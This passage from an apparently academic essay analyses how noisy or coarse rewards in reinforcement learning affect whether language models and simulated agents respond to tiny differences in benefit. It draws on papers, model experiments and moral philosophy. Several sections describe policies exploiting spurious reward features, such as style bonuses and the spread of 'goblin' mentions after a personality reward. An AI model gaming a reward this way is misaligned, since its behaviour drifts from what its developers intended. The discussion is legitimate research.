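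When J is small, random movement in individual runs can decide the outcome. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning leaves this out because it comes from an equation for the policy's average movement. In the two-action random walk described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no division by the group's spread, practically no runs settle on the wrong answer at J = 0.2, but 14 percent do at J = 0.01 and 45 percent do at J = 0.001. To keep these failures equally rare as J shrinks, the learning rate must fall in proportion to J. The average movement is proportional to both J and the learning rate, so the training needed then grows with 1/J², which agrees with the (σ/Δ)² law.

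With a fixed KL penalty, noisy rewards also lead to a strictly lower final success rate, however long training lasts, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026). The best penalised policy multiplies the initial odds of a right answer by e^(gap/β). For a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000. With p = 0.4, the gap falls to 0.2 and the multiplier to e², or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the best policy then gives the right answer 88 percent of the time instead of nearly always.

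### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can restore the original gap. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻),

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are again the shares of wrong answers passed and right answers failed. If both are 0.4, a pass becomes 3 and a fail becomes −2. A right answer then earns 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. The correction has also multiplied the noise by five, so the standard deviation is now 2.45 and the signal-to-noise ratio is the same as before.

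The correction still improved accuracy on school mathematics problems. El Mansouri and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards, since the division would cancel any rescaling. For standard GRPO, they also replace the spread with an estimate of its noise-free value. When the grader passed 40 percent of wrong answers and failed 50 percent of right ones, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 48.4 to 56.3 percent, compared with 74.3 percent without noise.

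The gain may come from a change in the strength of training, because multiplying the rewards by 1/J has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the weight of the KL penalty by J. Something other than recovered information must have contributed in at least one case, because Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0 percent with the correction under light noise, compared with 65.7 percent without any noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction can act as regularisation, which helps the model generalise.

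The correction also requires data. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the number of answers of known correctness needed to estimate the error rates grows with 1/J², so a grader poor enough to hide a difference almost completely also takes a lot of data to correct. For a grader with J = 0.2, estimating J to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 22,000 right answers and as many wrong ones under their bound.

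### Reward models that rank equally good answers

A learned reward model can have the reverse problem, giving clearly different scores to answers of the same value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament had several events, so the name of any event's winner is a correct answer. One widely used reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won neither, so a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one.

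Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a given tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other. Standard tests of reward models mostly measure discriminative ability. In the Wimbledon example, with a tolerance of 3 points, the reward model scored 83 percent on discriminative ability and 25 percent on specificity.

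Even a reward model that always ranks better answers higher can have very low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the reward model adds an evenly distributed error of up to half a step in either direction. Two answers on different steps never swap places, but for a tolerance of ε steps, specificity is only ε(2 − ε), which is 19 percent at ε = 0.1. The error is fixed and depends on features of the answer such as style, so the policy can learn to produce those features. Dividing rewards by the group's spread can speed this up.

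Viswanathan and colleagues propose merging reward-model scores that are too close to distinguish reliably. They run the reward model several times with random parts of its network switched off, measure how much each score varies, and group answers into clusters that receive equal reward. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style, training on the raw scores led the policy to pursue style at the expense of instructions, while training on clustered scores preserved performance on the main task. On tests of instruction-following and mathematics, clustering was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better.

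These experiments are evidence against a general insensitivity to small reward differences, because the policies learned reward differences that reflected no difference in value. But the remedy, clustering the rewards, would also remove small differences that are real. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality has a limited number of levels, partly because people can perceive only so many, but an impersonal sum of value has no such levels. If a reward model scored A and B at their true averages of 5.01 and 5.00 and the clustering merged them, the difference in reward would be zero and more data could not restore it.

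Rounding does much less harm when it happens after fresh noise enters the rewards than when it happens before. If the town rounded each day's result to a whole number of days of illness, A would still earn 0.01 more than B on average, because noise would push A's results over a rounding boundary slightly more often. Rounding would add about 1/12 to the variance, which would raise the number of trials needed by only about 8 percent.

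### Credit spread over many turns

When an agent takes many actions before it receives a reward, the other actions add noise to the reward signal for any one of them. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) distinguishes critical turns, where the choice affects the outcome, from routine turns, where every available choice leads to the same distribution of outcomes. For a coding agent, choosing which file to repair might be critical, and choosing between two equivalent commands for running the tests might be routine.

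GRPO normally gives every turn in a run the same advantage. If the run succeeds, all its routine choices become more likely, even though the alternatives would have worked equally well. These updates cancel on average but add variance, a problem Pernot and Retault call signal dilution. Adding routine turns without adding critical ones leaves the expected update roughly the same, but its variance grows with the total number of turns. Estimating a separate advantage for each turn avoids this extra variance. Under their assumptions, the improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are critical.

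The test used an artificial environment and a small neural network. The agent had to choose the right door at a few critical points, separated by routine choices between equivalent paths. Estimating advantages turn by turn gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as using one advantage for the whole run when every turn was critical, and 17.4 times as high when one turn in 51 was critical. The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

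The effect on learning was much smaller. With one critical turn in 51, using a single advantage for the whole run took about 2.1 times as many training steps to reach the target as the other method (95 percent interval 1.8 to 2.5). When every turn was critical, the two methods took about equally long. If the number of steps were inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, the slowdown between these two cases would have been more than fiftyfold. The two measurements are not fully comparable, because the ratio was calculated at the start of training with exact advantages, while the training runs used advantages estimated from samples. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the third step of the negative argument, which goes from the weak signal in each update to a failure to learn, because predictions based on a low ratio at the start of training can greatly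 overstate how much longer learning will take.

Tiny differences remain hard to learn with turn-by-turn advantages because the agent has to estimate those advantages too. Pernot and Retault show that the benefit levels off once the variance of the estimation error exceeds ρ. Their theory also classifies each turn as either critical or routine. A choice worth 0.01 days would count as critical but contribute almost as little signal as a routine one.

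### One reward for a whole team

Suppose now that m agents each look after one district of the town. Each chooses between A and B, and all of them receive the town's total as their reward. Illness avoided in each district varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, so the variance of the total is mσ². An agent that switches from B to A still raises the total by only Δ. Replacing σ² with mσ² in the analyst's formula gives

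n = 2z² × m × (σ/Δ)²,

which is m times as many trials as an agent would need if it saw only its own district's result. All the agents can learn from the same days, so the number of days also grows m times, not m² times.

The learning rate must fall in the same proportion. In the random-walk formula, the ratio that determines the outcome becomes Δ/(ηmσ²). The table uses Δ = 0.01, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, which was small enough for a single agent.

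| Agents in the team | Standard deviation of the total | Trials of each action for 97.5% reliability | Chance that an agent reaches 99% on B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 77,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 770,000 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 7.7 million | 49% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 77 million | 49.9% |

Rewarding the agents with the team's average instead of its total doesn't change the amount of data needed, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number. But a single judge who scores the average might add an error with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of team size. In a team of m agents, each agent's effect on the average is Δ/m, so once the judge's error is the main source of noise, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to m².

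Correlation between districts also makes the problem worse. If bad weather affects them all and the correlation between any two is 0.1, the variance of the total for 100 agents is about 1,090σ² instead of 100σ². A baseline that accounts for the weather could remove most of this shared variation, since the agents' choices don't affect the weather.

### Replacing one agent's action

Difference rewards are designed to remove the noise from the other agents. Each agent receives the team's actual total minus the total the team would have achieved if that agent had taken a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The other districts contribute the same amount to both totals, so their contributions cancel. The subtracted total does not depend on the agent's choice, so A still earns exactly Δ more than B. The remaining variance comes from the agent's own district and is between σ² and 2σ² if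 luck under the default action is independent of luck under the chosen one. The agent then needs between 77,000 and 154,000 trials of each action, regardless of team size.

The luck in the other districts cancels only if it is the same in both totals. Each day happens only once in the real town, so developers would need a simulator or a reliable model to work out the second total. If they simulated another day with independent luck, the difference between the two totals would have a variance of about 2mσ², twice that of the ordinary team reward. The cancellation is also incomplete if the agents' actions interact, for example because two agents can prevent the same case of illness.

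A simulator that can repeat exactly the same random events also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose it runs the same day in the agent's own district once with A and once with B, and the two results have a correlation of 0.99. The variance of their difference is then 0.02σ² instead of 2σ², and about 770 pairs of runs are enough to identify A with 97.5 percent reliability. The earlier lower bound of about 225,000 trials does not apply here because it assumed that each trial shows the result of only one action, with new random events each time.

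### Re-running a team of language models

When a team of language models communicates only through text, researchers can replace an action and observe what follows. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate how much each message contributed to the final result. They return the team to the point just before a message, sample several alternatives, and let the rest of the team continue from each one. The message's value is the average final reward after it minus the average after the alternatives. They describe a closely related baseline as a relative of difference rewards, for which they cite David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (2001).

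The replacement should be another message the agent might have sent. Some methods delete the message instead. Chen and colleagues show that deletion changes what later agents read and introduces an error that more runs cannot reduce. The error is the same for every alternative message at a given point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it may make comparisons between different agents wrong.

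If a decision point receives B runs, divided equally among n alternatives, the noise in each estimated advantage has variance

σ² × n² / (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the final reward after a given message. Each alternative has B/n runs, so its own average contributes σ²n/B, and the average of the others adds a further σ²n/(B(n − 1)). The formula contains no term for the number of agents. In tests on six workflows with between 2 and 10 decision points, the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted one.

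This is consistent with the result that a team of m needs m times as much data, because the two calculations hold different things constant. In the town, the reward is a sum, so σ² grows with each added agent. A language-model team that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise has a reward variance of at most 0.25, however many agents contribute. The number of decisions still matters when the total budget is fixed, because each of K decision points receives 1/K of the runs. Chen and colleagues note that eight runs spread over five decision points are too few to compare two alternatives at each. Δ also shrinks if each message has less influence on the outcome in a larger team.

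In a two-agent team, with four alternatives and four continuations of each, the rankings of the alternatives from two halves of the data had an average correlation of 0.64. Over five training runs, a two-agent team trained with the method scored 8.3 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than one trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the two comparison methods.

A few continuations were evidently enough to reveal differences in value between that team's messages. Chen and colleagues relate the agreement between the two halves to the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the alternatives' chances of success had a standard deviation of 0.01 around 50 percent, that share would be below 0.001 with four continuations of each alternative. Raising the share to 0.5 would take about 5,000 continuations of each alternative at every decision point.

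## Evidence from finished language models

Developers rarely publish how a single reward affected a model in everyday use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. A later investigation traced much of the increase to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

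OpenAI had used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its staff audited, outputs containing creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" scored higher under this reward than outputs for the same task without them. The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in responses to those prompts, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without the instructions.

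### How a slight preference adds up

Training can pick up even a weak preference like this, because a word can appear in answers to almost any prompt. If mentioning a goblin raised the reward by as little as A's advantage in the town, the analyst would again need 77,000 answers with a goblin and 77,000 without. No single prompt comes up that often, but 77,000 different prompts would work as well if mentioning a goblin raised the reward in most of them. The word plays the same role here as the number of leaflets did earlier.

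The effect can also compound over successive stages of training. In the earlier example of a KL penalty, with Δ at 0.01 and β at 0.1, one stage raised the odds of the better action by only 10.5 percent. But if ten such stages each use the previous model as the reference, the odds of a goblin appearing rise by 172 percent, about as much as the increase after GPT-5.1. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, since OpenAI does not describe its training in enough detail to test it.

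The case also doesn't establish that the difference in reward was small. OpenAI says it gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but doesn't report the size of the difference or the spread of the rewards around it. The figure of 76.2 percent is consistent with either a small difference or a large one. If the true difference was the same in every dataset and the exceptions were due to chance, it was only about 0.7 times the standard error of the comparison in a typical dataset. But a large bonus in three-quarters of the datasets and a large penalty in the rest would produce the same figure.

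The reward was probably not the only cause. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that imitation alone can spread such a habit. In that study, two small open models were fine-tuned on answers that always mentioned goblins, with separate copies trained under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. The habit carried over broadly to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed tied to the prompt used in training. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so the effect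 of these changes could not separate the two causes.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) measured the strength of a similar preference in people. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, continue the same 9,853 scientific abstracts. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through instruction and preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the first version's output and 124.9 times in the second's. They then showed people pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that the second version used more often and one with few. People preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4 percent of 4,039 ratings. If each rating compares two noisy scores, the difference is about 0.085σ, so the noise is about twelve times the difference, compared with a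 hundred times in the town.

Meta used direct preference optimization for this stage, a method that learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning but has the same ideal solution as maximizing a KL-penalized reward. With β at 0.1, a preference of 52.4 percent would multiply the odds of the favored kind of abstract by about 2.6. This is far less than the 29-fold rise of "underscore", though the comparison is rough because people judged whole abstracts rather than single words. Stronger preferences in Meta's own data, repeated rounds of training or another stage might explain the gap. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but acknowledge that the two versions also differ in other ways.

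### Choosing between sums of money

Tests of choice give more control over the size of the difference, because the researcher sets the amounts. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Nine of the models had gone through post-training, the stages that follow learning to predict text. For each of these nine, the study simulated 30 participants per condition, each as a separate series of queries.

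When a model rated one amount at a time, the rating grew roughly as a power of the amount, with fitted exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. An exponent of 1 would make the rating proportional to the amount. With an exponent of 0.1, a sixtyfold increase from £0.20 to £12 raises the rating by only about half.

The models also chose between sure amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes, and many of these choices were close. For example, the design allowed a choice between a sure £1.20 and an even chance of £2.50 or nothing, where the gamble is worth 5 pence more on average. Five of the nine models took the gamble in 94 to 99.9 percent of cases when it was worth more, and in at most 10 percent when it was worth less. The others followed expected value less closely. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 32 percent of cases when it was worth more and 23 percent when it was worth less, and GPT-4o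 mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less. These percentages combine near-ties with easy choices, so they do not measure how often a model would respond to a difference of 5 pence.

A model whose ratings rise only slightly with the amount of money can still choose the larger amount, because that amount still ranks higher, as with the flattened score for leaflets. Mistakes arise only when the ratings are noisy or rounded. For example, a model that gave whole-number ratings with an exponent of 0.1 might well rate £5.00 and £5.50 the same.

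A choice also shows the model both amounts at once. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, close to proportional. The isolated ratings would have predicted very different choices. Even with an exponent of 0.37, an agent that maximized its expected rating would prefer an even chance of a prize to a sure amount only if the prize was at least 6.5 times as large. Models that took nearly every favorable gamble were evidently not choosing by those ratings. Marks and Vollberg caution that this does not prove that ratings and choices draw on separate valuations, because the choice task always supplied a comparison and the isolated ratings never did.

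When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models took the sure amount. This preference could outweigh a small enough difference in expected value, so that a model would consistently turn down a slightly better gamble. Someone who saw only that choice might mistake risk aversion for a failure to notice the difference.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found smaller but consistent responses to price and quality. They offered 12 models a standard and a premium version of the same product, and raised the premium price in steps of about 8 percent until it had doubled. The ten models whose sensitivity they measured all chose the premium version less often at higher prices and more often at higher quality. Doubling the relative price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average. If the response is even across that range,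 a single step changes fewer than 2 choices in 100, and a rise from £5.00 to £5.01 changes about 4 in 10,000.

A small price difference can change a choice that is already almost balanced, but the wording of the situation had a far larger effect. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often after a cue that suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat, as after one that suggested a practical purchase.

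### Counting lives

An impersonal aggregate objective concerns benefits to other people, so tests that vary the number of people helped come closer to the question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which specified numbers of lives in different countries. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted utilities to the resulting probabilities. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability of choosing x over y is then

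Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

For quantities, the fitted utility often closely followed a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives or other units and a and b are constants. This is the same logarithmic flattening as in the leaflet example. To see what the curve implies for small differences, suppose a model chooses 2 lives over 1 in 99 percent of cases and s is the same for all outcomes.

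| Numbers of lives compared | Predicted choice of the larger number |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 99% |
| 11 and 10 | 63% |
| 101 and 100 | 51.3% |
| 1,001 and 1,000 | 50.1% |

The fitted noise doesn't establish that a language model chooses at random between saving 1,001 people and saving 1,000. The formula gives each outcome its own independent noise, so it leaves out the cancellation of shared errors described earlier, and a model given both numbers can compare them directly. A consistent habit can also appear as noise in the fit. If a model always picks the first option when it detects little difference, averaging over the two orders gives each option 50 percent, even though no choice was random.

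Whether a preference appears also depends on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that the same model consistently valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, and favored some countries only when it had to choose. Forced choices can therefore make a tie look like a preference, but a neutral option might hide a real but weak preference.

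A model's sensitivity to numbers also depends on the format in which it receives them. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of saved to sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. In text, most models acted more often as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B, for instance, acted about 10 percent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 percent at the best. When the same dilemmas were shown as pictures with the description embedded, the same model acted 30 to 35 percent of the time at every ratio, even though the ratios differ by far more than one life in a thousand. All six models could read the embedded text accurately, so the loss of sensitivity does not seem to come from misreading.

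A model can also refuse a benefit for reasons other than indifference. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as waiting. When asked to explain their decisions, models often called an offer of money for no waiting suspicious. A test that used small free benefits could therefore measure distrust of the offer.

### Whether reasoning helps

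Models trained to reason before answering appear to choose more precisely when the task has a calculable answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models came closer to maximizing expected payoff than conversational ones. The order of the options, and whether they were described as gains or losses, had little effect on the reasoning models. These models also behaved similarly whether the prompt stated the payoffs and probabilities or listed past outcomes, whereas conversational models behaved very differently in the two cases. Comparisons between paired open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning was a key factor in the differences between the two types of model. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can learn to calculate on one kind of problem and then use that skill to detect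 differences in others.

Reasoning helps less reliably when there is no agreed formula. Sun and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in four Qwen 3 models did not consistently reduce the influence of context and sometimes increased it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking moral rules. Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and enabling reasoning changed the results only marginally. But the study held the number of people fixed, so its results concern how much consequences influence a model's choices, not how finely the model distinguishes between them.

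### From stated values to behavior

A model can endorse helping everyone impartially without acting on small gains. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how strongly they agreed with statements about helping others impartially, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could greatly help others. Most agreed more strongly than a human sample did, although some of the larger models agreed less. Such agreement doesn't show whether a model would choose to prevent 5.01 days of illness rather than 5.00.

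Even a preference that reliably predicts choices may have no effect on other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models over policies and numbers of lives saved, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome in the top third of a model's ranking beat work for one in the bottom third only 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6.

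Adding an explicit instruction to try hard produced the better result 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were capable of better work. If large differences in fitted utility have no measurable effect on quality, tiny ones are unlikely to have any. But the experiment measured effort, and a model that works equally hard for every cause might still pick the better cause when offered a choice.

### Which stage of training is responsible

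A finished model has gone through pretraining on text, usually followed by supervised fine-tuning and some form of preference training or reinforcement learning. If it chooses to save 1,001 lives over 1,000, it might have learned to do so from arithmetic in its pretraining text, but a habit of ignoring the difference might come from the same text. Behavior alone cannot show which training stage was responsible, so the most useful evidence comes from comparing versions of a model at different stages.

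The tenth model in Marks and Vollberg's study was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Its isolated ratings had an exponent of about 0.07, as flat as those of many finished models. Noisy rewards cannot have caused this flatness, because the base model had received no post-training and so had not trained on any rewards. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from an earlier version of the prompts and the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment.

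*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models' stances on value-laden questions changed during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the stances, and preference optimization on widely used datasets then changed them very little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the answers differed more strongly, the same kind of training did shift the models' values. This resembles the prediction that a weak signal leaves a model's initial tendencies in place. But because the answers in the widely used datasets expressed similar values, the data may have contained almost no preference between values, rather than a real preference hidden by noise.

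The contrast with word use may come from how consistent the preferences are. Juzek and Ward measured a slight preference for the same words across abstracts on many subjects, so the effects of such preferences could add up during training. Preferences about values may conflict from one prompt to the next, or may be absent from most of the data.

No published study appears to have compared copies of one model from immediately before and after reinforcement learning by testing them on choices between options whose benefits differ by a small, known amount. If both copies always chose the larger benefit, that training could not be the source of the ability. If only the later copy did, the experimenters would still need to repeat the training with different random draws, because a single run might have settled on the larger benefit by chance.

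## Does missing small differences make an agent indifferent to tiny impersonal gains?

Suppose an experiment showed that an agent trained in the town takes A no more often than B. According to step 6 of the negative argument, that agent would be practically indifferent to the extra 0.01 days of avoided illness. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to pursue gains this small. But even if the agent has such a reason, it might miss the gain without being indifferent to it.

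### Why tiny gains might count

Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances or very small effects when large numbers are involved. The town's 0.01 days might be a 1 percent chance of sparing someone a whole day of illness, or it might mean sparing 10,000 people a total of 14 minutes of illness, which is less than a tenth of a second each.

Parfit illustrates small chances with a US presidential election. He assumes that one vote in a large marginal state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding the result, and that the population is two hundred million. The expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is then twice the average American's net benefit from that candidate's victory, so an altruist should vote if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Small chances also matter when people take them often.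 If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components with a one-in-a-million daily chance of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignored such chances could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

In Parfit's main example of small effects, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice once he has had a tenth of a pint. Suppose pain cannot change by an unnoticeable amount. Then a man's thirst is at least as bad after the 101st pint as after the 100th, and so on up to the 1,000th. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that it carries over along such a chain, a full pint relieves his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does. That is absurd, and Parfit concludes that pain can change imperceptibly. He adds that anyone who gives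 up transitivity instead must still admit that acts with unnoticeable effects can be wrong, because together they can cause great suffering.

Kagan's argument in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) relies on thresholds. In his example, a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 change nothing, and one causes a farm to raise and slaughter 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken. The butcher doesn't respond to most purchases, but his orders still rise by an average of one chicken per purchase.

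Kagan accepts that this calculation fails if no single act could cross a threshold. Suppose a thousand people each control a switch that slightly raises the electric current through a victim, who can never feel the difference that one switch makes. According to the summary in *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), Kagan answers that this case is logically impossible, because at least one of the switches must change what the victim feels.

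Barnett's *No Free Lunch* reaches a similar conclusion without a long chain of steps. Ten thousand thirsty travelers stand on a staircase, one per step, with one drop of water on step 1, two drops on step 2 and so on up to 10,000. The traveler at the bottom proposes to move to the top while everyone else moves down a step. If one drop never affects anyone's suffering, the move greatly helps one traveler and harms nobody, so it reduces total suffering. Yet if the travelers are all alike, the staircase looks the same as before. They could repeat the move 10,000 times and end up where they started, having supposedly reduced total suffering each time. Barnett concludes that a single drop can make a difference to someone's suffering.

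### The objections of Nefsky and Budolfson

Julia Nefsky is the best-known critic of the argument that some step must make a difference. As Barnett reports, she objects that it treats an unsolved paradox as a proof. The same reasoning implies that removing some single hair must make a man bald, and many philosophers don't accept that conclusion. The victim's answer to "Are you in pain?" must change at some switch, but Nefsky questions whether such answers match sensations exactly.

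In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky wants to explain why each person has a reason to help in these cases, and does not conclude that people may ignore them. She argues that appeals to fairness or group membership cannot explain this unless the person's act could help bring about the outcome. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) retell one of her examples in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*. Three people want to buy food for starving hikers from a machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has $5, another $10 and the third a quarter. The quarter cannot buy an extra bar, so its owner has little or no reason to put it in. Nye and colleagues go further than Nefsky and argue that the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the expected benefit of contributing.

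Mark Budolfson objects that people often know they are far from any threshold. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* quotes Budolfson's example of Richard, who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase will not affect how many shirts Richard prints, so the expected effect is far below the average effect.

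Hedden replies that spare stock moves the thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them. The expected effect falls close to zero only for someone who knows roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Meat buyers rarely know this, and a small change in profits could also affect farmers' investment decisions years later. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) adds that demand is harder to predict when social movements encourage people to change what they buy.

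The same article answers another of Nefsky's examples, in which a thousand torturers share one victim and each gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. If the pain each torturer can expect to add is outweighed by the pleasure of a massage, an expected-value calculation permits every torturer to take part. But the article argues that the massages together would then outweigh the suffering. The example would therefore be an objection to adding up benefits across people, and would not show whether small contributions have effects.

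Much of this dispute does not apply to an agent whose objective is to reduce days of illness. The total is a number, so the difference between the first and last totals in any series equals the sum of the differences at each step. If the total changes by a day over the whole series, at least one step must change it. Nefsky's objection matters more if the objective is to reduce felt suffering, because it may then be unclear whether a tiny change in water or current changes the total at all. Budolfson's objection applies to either objective, but only where an action's effects pass through a threshold that the agent knows is far away.

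### Having a reason and having a disposition

These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do, while noisy training affects what it is disposed to do. If Parfit is right, an agent that passes up A makes a mistake, but it doesn't follow that a trained agent will tend to avoid that mistake. Nor does an agent's failure to respond to a gain show that the gain is worthless. The negative argument needs only the claim about dispositions, so its conclusion would be true of an agent that never responded to 0.01 days even if everyone agreed that 0.01 days mattered.

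The distinction also matters for designing tests, because sometimes an agent has no reason to respond. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses cases in which someone else would do the same thing if the agent didn't. In an example from Bernard Williams, a chemist can refuse a job developing weapons, but another chemist will then take it and do equivalent work. An impersonal objective assigns the same value to the outcome whichever chemist does the work. Similarly, if another agent in the town were certain to do A whenever the first agent didn't, the first agent could choose B without reducing the total. An experimenter who saw this choice might wrongly conclude that the agent did not care about 0.01 days.

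### Improving one option slightly

Philosophers often test for indifference by slightly improving, or "sweetening", one of two options. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take the first if it comes with an extra penny. Someone choosing between careers in law and music might have no preference, and still have none after the law firm adds a small sum to its offer. This second person isn't indifferent in the strict sense, because someone who valued the two careers exactly equally would now prefer law. Some philosophers say such options are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

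To apply the test to a trained agent, the experimenter must give it a way to learn about the improvement, either by stating it in the agent's input or by changing the rewards and training the agent again. Suppose the town's agent has a separate score for each action and does not read descriptions of their effects. The table shows how the three outcomes of training respond when A improves from 5.01 to 5.02 days and B stays at 5.00. The first two rows assume that any further training is too brief to move the policy, and the last assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty with β at 0.1.

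| Outcome of training | A chosen before | A chosen after | Preferred action, if preferring means choosing more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probabilities kept | 30% | 30% | B |
| Arbitrary commitment to B | 1% | 1% | B |
| Weak preference for A | 52.5% | 55% | A |

A strictly indifferent agent would switch to taking A every time, but none of these agents does. The agent that kept its initial probabilities shows no sign of weighing the actions. Its 30 percent probability is left over from before training. If A suddenly avoided 50 days of illness, that probability would stay the same until enough new rewards arrived.

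The agent that committed to B by chance looks more like one that strongly prefers B, though its behavior is closer to a habit than to a preference. Someone who prefers B would usually switch if A improved enough, but without further training, no improvement in A would change this agent's choice. The result could be different if the agent used shared features or could read a description of the effects. An agent whose score for each action rises with the number of days avoided would respond to the improvement at once, and experimenters could then measure how much better A has to be before the agent chooses it.

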